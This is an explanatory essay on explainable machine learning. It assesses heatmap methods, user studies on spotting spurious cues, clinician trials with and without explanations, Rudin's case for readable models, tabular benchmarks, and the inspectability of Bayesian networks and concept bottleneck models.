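A doctor may find it reassuring when a heatmap for a chest X-ray highlights the same area that a radiologist would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten common abnormalities, and all seven did worse. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident.

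This comparison measures plausibility, because it scores the heatmap against where a radiologist looks rather than what the network used. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tube and score badly. A low score can therefore mean that the heatmap misrepresents what the network used, or that the network uses the wrong part of the image. A hospital would need a different heatmap in the first case and a different classifier in the second.

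A map that outlines an object well may not help people judge a prediction either. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction. In a separate test on everyday photographs, telling participants what the picture showed slightly lowered their accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because participants then chose maps that outlined the named object neatly, which is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right.

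### Finding a hidden flaw

A hospital might want to know whether its classifier depends on something it shouldn't, such as a label that one clinic prints on its X-rays. The students who noticed the snow in LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier had an easy task, because snow is easy to see and the classifier was built to fail.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried a harder version with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants assessed dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a cue planted in the training images. Only one group, chosen at random, knew that such cues might be present. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

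The study tested three kinds of explanation and included a group that saw only predictions. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. The third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
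|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The flawed model's median rating was below the midpoint of the scale only among people who had been warned and had TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

This is a little too strong for SmoothGrad and TCAV. Without a warning, people who saw either of them rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because people who were warned and saw no explanation rated the flawed model one point higher than the sound one, which can't be the effect of an explanation. The influential training images made no difference to the median rating.

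Heatmaps would be hard to use for this purpose. In separate tests on X-rays, the maps highlighted a hospital tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. For a cue with no definite place or shape, such as a blurred background, the maps gave little indication that the model relied on it, even to someone who knew about the cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes an automated way to score explanation methods. Such a score could show that an explanation contains some trace of a cue, but to detect the cue, people would still have to notice the trace and recognise what it meant.

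### Making better decisions together

Hospitals ultimately need to know whether doctors diagnose better with explanations than with the model's predictions alone, but there is little good evidence on this. A recent systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias, and several of these did not measure diagnosis.

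In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map.

| Help available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Prediction | 87.7% |
| Prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

The prediction made a significant difference, but the map's additional effect was not significant. If every surgeon read every scan, 0.8 percentage points is about seven more correct readings out of 875. If the order of the conditions mattered, it probably favoured the map, since the surgeons saw the map last, after two chances to consider the scan.

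The other studies in this group are harder to interpret. In one, 118 people without medical expertise saw explanations from LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or a program that generated counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But every group received an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether any of the three methods was better than no explanation. Another study surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM high ratings for trust and understandability. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with Grad-CAM's poor record at locating abnormalities, unless the clinicians were judging how the maps looked.

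The largest experiment of this kind tested what happens when the model is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with explanations (226) or without them (231). Each participant read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The outcome was the share of correct diagnoses.

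Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions and explanations from a standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy to 11.3 points below baseline, and adding explanations did not reduce the harm.

The 4.4 points are the combined effect of predictions and explanations, so we can't credit them all to the explanations. The result for the biased model matters more for safety, because people often recommend explanations as protection against such models. The clinicians were reading written cases, not treating patients, so the effect could differ in size in a hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports Jabbour's view that researchers need to develop better explanation tools. Whether better tools would be enough depends on why the current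 ones fail.

### Why explanations often fail to help

One account is that an explanation makes a model's advice look competent, so people check it less and follow it even when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. Another is that busy people don't pay much attention to explanations. A third is that people read the explanation but find nothing in it that would let them verify the answer. For example, a doctor would expect to see a heatmap centred on the lungs whether a diagnosis of pneumonia was correct or false.

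If explanations cause over-reliance, people should do worse when a wrong prediction comes with an explanation than when it comes alone. If people ignore explanations or can't use them to check anything, adding one should make little difference. The results for the biased model fit the second pattern better. The clinicians relied too much on the model, but nothing suggests that the explanations were the cause.

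When an explanation leaves people's accuracy unchanged, they may not have paid attention to it, or it may have given them nothing to verify. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but two newer study designs could. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulated intensive care unit where physicians wore eye trackers while they treated six patients with sepsis, with safe or unsafe recommendations from an AI system. The recordings show whether a physician who accepted unsafe advice had looked at the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* gave doctors false explanations in ten cases, without telling them, by shuffling which feature went with which contribution. If doctors find a shuffled explanation as convincing as a real one, they can't be using its content.

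The third account also explains why simple examples can help as much as heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues in which heatmaps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images. With a similar image, a person can compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same kind of bird, which a heatmap doesn't let them do.

What a user can verify depends on the kind of explanation and what the user already knows. If the rejected university applicant sees "expected grades: no, −3.39" but has the grades, they can tell that the record is wrong. The same line would not help an admissions officer decide whether −3.39 is a reasonable weight for missing grades.

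### When explanations have helped

Explanations have most clearly helped when they point to a feature that has a name and that an expert knows shouldn't matter. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. On closer inspection, a visit from a priest turned out to strongly predict imminent death. Any clinician can see the problem, since the visit presumably reflects what the staff and family already expect. If visiting habits changed, the model's predictions could become wrong. Alex DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and other methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 on X-rays, and found that the models relied on shortcuts. These cases show that explanations can expose flaws, but nobody knows how many flaws people have missed in models they inspected the same way.

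The warned participants who used TCAV had a similar advantage because they had a specific suspicion and a method that could test it. For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend choosing images that contain the suspected cue and computing the attribution for the class that the cue is supposed to indicate. An engineer who suspects that a hospital tag makes a network predict "pre-puberty" would need X-rays with the tag and a map for that class. Since these maps can also highlight a tag that the network ignores, the engineer would still need to test the tag's effect directly.

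Training may help too. In the study of weights of evidence, participants who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate answers, including some with little experience of machine learning. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so those who spent longer may have been more careful in general.

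## Building an inspectable model instead of explaining an opaque one

Better explanations are one response to these results. Another is to stop explaining opaque classifiers and use ones that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her argument has three premises:

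1. A post hoc explanation cannot be wholly faithful to an opaque model.
2. When the features are meaningful, a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.
3. High-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, need reasons that are faithful to the model.

Rudin concludes that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. For some of these decisions, she proposes a rule against deploying an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are.

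### Whether a post hoc explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. She is thinking mainly of surrogates. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misrepresents it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

A surrogate that closely matches a program's outputs can still mislead people about which features the program uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't use it.

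Her argument holds against surrogates, but an explanation can be true without reproducing the whole model. In the admissions example, missing grades and a failed exam guarantee rejection. That statement is exactly true of the classifier, although it isn't enough to rebuild the classifier. Counterfactual explanations can also be exactly true. For large neural networks, however, exact explanations are slow to compute or list hundreds of pixels, so people usually receive approximations.

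Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps than with the model's output alone. The gain in the study of neurosurgeons was only 0.8 points, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task. Neither result shows that the maps were faithful to the model, and an average gain in accuracy doesn't give a patient the reason for their diagnosis.

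### The accuracy of readable models on tables

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules found by a program called CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. So the example shows that a short public rule can match a secret one, but not that it can match the best complex model.

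CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard, though CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. A related program, RiskSLIM, produces a scorecard with five yes/no items about age and prior arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds of a new arrest, so the scorecard has the same form as the admissions sum.

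Mumuni and Mumuni illustrate the opposite view with a diagram in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises, but they add that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Rudin criticises a similar diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA because it is not based on data. Recent benchmarks provide some data on how accuracy relates to interpretability.

The strongest readable competitor in them is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It is a generalised additive model, which replaces each fixed weight in a linear model with a curve:

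score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features. A person can plot each term and read off its contribution to any prediction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the accuracy of EBMs as comparable to that of the best opaque models.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. It rates models by Elo, a score based on pairwise comparisons in which a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss. It also reports improvability, which is how much lower the best method's error is than the model's own, as a percentage averaged across datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a later version of the leaderboard with 99 entries.

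| Model | Elo, 2025 | Improvability, 2025 | Elo, 2026 | Improvability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Highest-rated model | 1,569 | 6.4% | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Both measures depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a change between the years doesn't mean a model got better or worse. Within each year, the EBM is far ahead of the linear model and clearly behind LightGBM. The gap in 2026 implies that LightGBM would win about 71% of its comparisons with the EBM.

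The highest-rated model of 2026 is a tabular foundation model, which is trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, and then makes predictions for a new table from its labelled rows without further training. The ratings imply that it would beat the EBM about 98% of the time. The first three rows of the ratings table describe combinations of several tuned versions of each model. A combination of EBMs is harder to read than a single one, so if anything the table understates how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model.

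These averages count against the general claim that readable models are equally accurate, but they are consistent with Rudin's claim that they often are. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten classifiers identified people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to a US health survey, in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack a higher score than a randomly chosen person who has not.

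With all 39 features, every model scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933. Two of the features, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often result from the condition the models were supposed to detect. Removing them lowered each model's score by about 0.05, ten times the largest difference between models afterwards. The EBM then scored 0.8430, the best foundation model 0.8440 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while that foundation model took about 19 minutes.

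*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Even a small difference in a benchmark can matter, though, because in a screening programme it could mean missed diagnoses.

The loss of accuracy is likely to be largest when many features act together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Suppose a case is a "yes" when an odd number of three fair, independent coin tosses land heads. No single toss or pair of tosses gives any information about the class, so an additive model with pair terms does no better than chance. A decision tree that checks all three tosses classifies every case correctly.

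Researchers are also trying to make the newer models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The user can read the curves, but the network that produces them remains opaque.

### Images and text

For images, a short rule or a set of curves over single pixels would explain little. Rudin instead proposes prototype networks, like those in the HIVE studies, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. An image's similarities to the prototypes determine the prediction, but the HIVE participants had trouble judging those similarities.

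People can sometimes build an inspectable model for text by first extracting meaningful features. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed version of the data, accuracy varied by at most 1% between algorithms. Reading the results, correcting the data and building better features improved accuracy much more, and the most accurate models were sparse. This approach suits a prediction task with a limited set of relevant facts, but it offers no readable substitute for a language model that has to answer arbitrary questions.

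### Many models with almost the same accuracy

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate readable models to exist. For a limited dataset, many different models usually achieve nearly the best accuracy. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a plausibility argument. The set may contain no model that a person can read, or the readable ones may be too hard to find.

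The university could replace the admissions classifier with a simple rule that admits everyone with both work experience and the expected grades and rejects everyone else. If the classifier's own probabilities are correct, it classifies 97.34% of applicants correctly, and the rule 97.17%. The university would lose 0.17 percentage points of accuracy but could state its whole policy in one sentence.

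But the two models disagree about almost 1% of applicants. For example, the original admits a first-time applicant who has work experience and an exam pass but no grades, and the short rule rejects them. "You lacked the expected grades" would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the short rule's decision, but it would leave out that the university had a slightly more accurate model that would have admitted the applicant. A readable model lets people see the reasons for its decisions, but that doesn't justify choosing it over another model.

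The heart study is a less certain example. The EBM's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.986 with those of the tree-based models, but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, despite similar accuracy. Part of that difference may arise because Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave heart attacks extra weight when they trained the EBM and the trees, but not the foundation models. This weighting changes the scale of the probabilities even if the models rank people similarly.

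### Why a decision might need a readable model

Rudin's third premise rests partly on how people must use a score. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to account for it separately. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and have some idea how much to adjust. Clerical errors are also more likely with a model that has many inputs, and its inputs are harder to check than three rules about age and prior offences. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

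Reading a model can reveal a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that an additive model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals had given these patients more intensive care, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Because asthma had its own term in the model, the researchers could see the problem and correct it.

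Some repairs don't need a readable model, however. In the heart study, a single threshold detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Editing the EBM's terms reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Using separate thresholds for women and men, which works with any model, reduced it to 1.3, which was not significantly different. The EBM's advantage was showing where the gap came from. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features acted as proxies for sex.

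Hatherley and colleagues would add that opacity causes several problems, some of which have other remedies. Evidence about a model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses can justify a doctor in relying on it. That is a good reply for a doctor deciding whether to trust a model in general, but it doesn't help a defendant who wants to dispute one score. Rudin's premise is strongest in cases like the defendant's.

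### What an auditor can read in a Bayesian network

In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a 2014 handbook chapter, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm approves fewer black mortgage applicants, although it never receives their race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. They argue that a decision tree or Bayesian network is much easier to inspect, so an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor areas.

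A Bayesian network does offer an auditor more to check:

- The variables have names, such as "address" or "income".
- Each table makes a limited claim, for example that 60% of smokers have bronchitis. A specialist can compare that number with published research.
- Each missing arrow is a claim of independence, which an auditor can test against data.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that a single weight in a neural network usually doesn't correspond to a claim that a specialist could check. With an inspectable model, their auditor could see that address affects the decision, but if race isn't one of the model's variables, the auditor would need other data to tell whether address is standing in for race.

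### Where reading the network is not enough

The arrows are easy to misread as causes. Lacave and Díez point out that, mathematically, a link considered by itself has no meaning. Smoking and bronchitis in the Asia network have these joint probabilities:

| | Bronchitis | No bronchitis |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Non-smoker | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Two different networks produce this table:

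- Smoking → bronchitis: 50% of people smoke. Bronchitis affects 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers.
- Bronchitis → smoking: 45% of people have bronchitis. Of these, 66.7% smoke, compared with 36.4% of the rest.

Suppose one network has an arrow from smoking to bronchitis and another has the arrow reversed. The two are Markov equivalent, which means that no amount of data on who smokes and who has bronchitis can distinguish them. But if the arrows are read as causes, the networks predict different effects of a drug that cured all bronchitis. In the first network, 50% of people would still smoke. In the second, the figure would fall to 36.4%, which is absurd, but we know that only from medical knowledge.

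Data can determine the direction of some arrows. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two networks imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are places where two unconnected variables point to a common child. Tuberculosis and lung cancer form a collider in the Asia network, so reversing either of their arrows to the common child would change the independences that the network implies.

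Some variables in a learned network may also lack names. If nobody had recorded smoking, a learning program might add a hidden variable to account for the link between lung cancer and bronchitis. The program could infer from the data that this variable has two states, but not whether it stands for smoking, polluted air or a mixture, so an analyst who calls it "smoking" is proposing an interpretation. The analyst could also swap the labels of the two states, along with the matching table entries, without changing any prediction.

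Large networks are also hard to inspect. A yes/no variable with ten yes/no parents needs a table of 1,024 rows. Even a person who checked every row might be unable to work out the network's answers, because they depend on how all the tables combine. Zhang and Darwiche note that the jointree algorithm, an influential method of exact inference, takes time exponential in a quantity called width. The algorithm groups the variables into clusters, and the width is the size of the largest cluster minus one. With a width of 30, the largest cluster has more than two billion combinations of values if all its variables are yes/no.

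Developers use software to inspect large networks. HEPAR-II is a Bayesian network for diagnosing liver disorders, and one published version has 70 variables and 123 arrows. Lacave and Díez report that it was debugged using the explanation facility of Elvira, a program that colours each arrow by the direction of its influence. A physician can look for an arrow whose colour contradicts medical knowledge without reading the underlying probability table. Lacave and Díez also recommend examining the reasoning in cases that a system gets right, because wrong reasoning can lead to a correct diagnosis.

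A readable network can still be wrong about the world. The Asia network, which has eight variables, has no directed path from smoking to tuberculosis, although smoking is a known risk factor for the disease. Anyone can see that the arrow is missing, but only someone who knows the medicine will recognise this as a mistake.

### Named concepts between the image and the decision

A photograph or a letter has no column called "work experience". A concept bottleneck model creates one. A neural network first estimates a list of named concepts from the raw input, and a simpler model then decides from those concepts alone:

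input → concepts → decision

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named this design the concept bottleneck model in 2020 and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. Training usually requires people to label the concepts in many examples, but a user can then see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that are wrong. The explanation covers only the step from concepts to decision, so it doesn't show why the network marked a letter as describing work experience. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that building explanations into a model can reduce its accuracy.

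*XNNTab* (2025) trains a neural network on tabular data without constraining the features it learns. A sparse autoencoder then separates these features into simpler ones, to which people can attach concepts. XNNTab was more accurate than readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched every opaque baseline, including the boosted-tree program XGBoost, on two datasets and was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on the others. People attach the concepts only after training, so the labels are open to the same doubt as the name of a hidden variable.

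A Bayesian network can serve as the readable part of a concept bottleneck model, and it can take the first network's uncertainty into account. Suppose a neural network reads the rejected applicant's transcript and gives a 20% probability that the grades meet the standard. The probability of admission is 0.9890 with the grades and 0.2552 without them, so the combined probability is

0.20 × 0.9890 + 0.80 × 0.2552 = 0.402

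The university would still reject the applicant, and it could see that a clearer copy of the transcript might change the result.

Arrows between the concepts let a correction to one update the probabilities of the others. If a doctor corrects "smoker" to "yes" in the Asia network, the probability of bronchitis rises from 45% to 60%. If the arrows represent causes, the model can also distinguish correcting a record from changing the patient, but this depends on the direction of the arrows, which the data may not determine.

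The concepts can also carry information that their names don't describe, a problem called leakage. Suppose the readable part is the admissions formula, which multiplies the network's score for "expected grades" by 5.57. If the two parts train together, the network might learn to give 0.20 to applicants from rich hometowns who lack the grades and 0 to everyone else who lacks them. The extra 0.20 adds 1.11 to the log-odds, and the rejected applicant was only 1.07 below the threshold. An otherwise identical applicant from a rich hometown would get in, and the explanation would show only some doubt about the grades.

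Rounding every score to yes or no would block this route, but it would also discard real uncertainty. The network could still give borderline transcripts a yes more often for some hometowns than for others. An auditor can detect leakage by comparing the scores of applicants with the same true grades but different hometowns.
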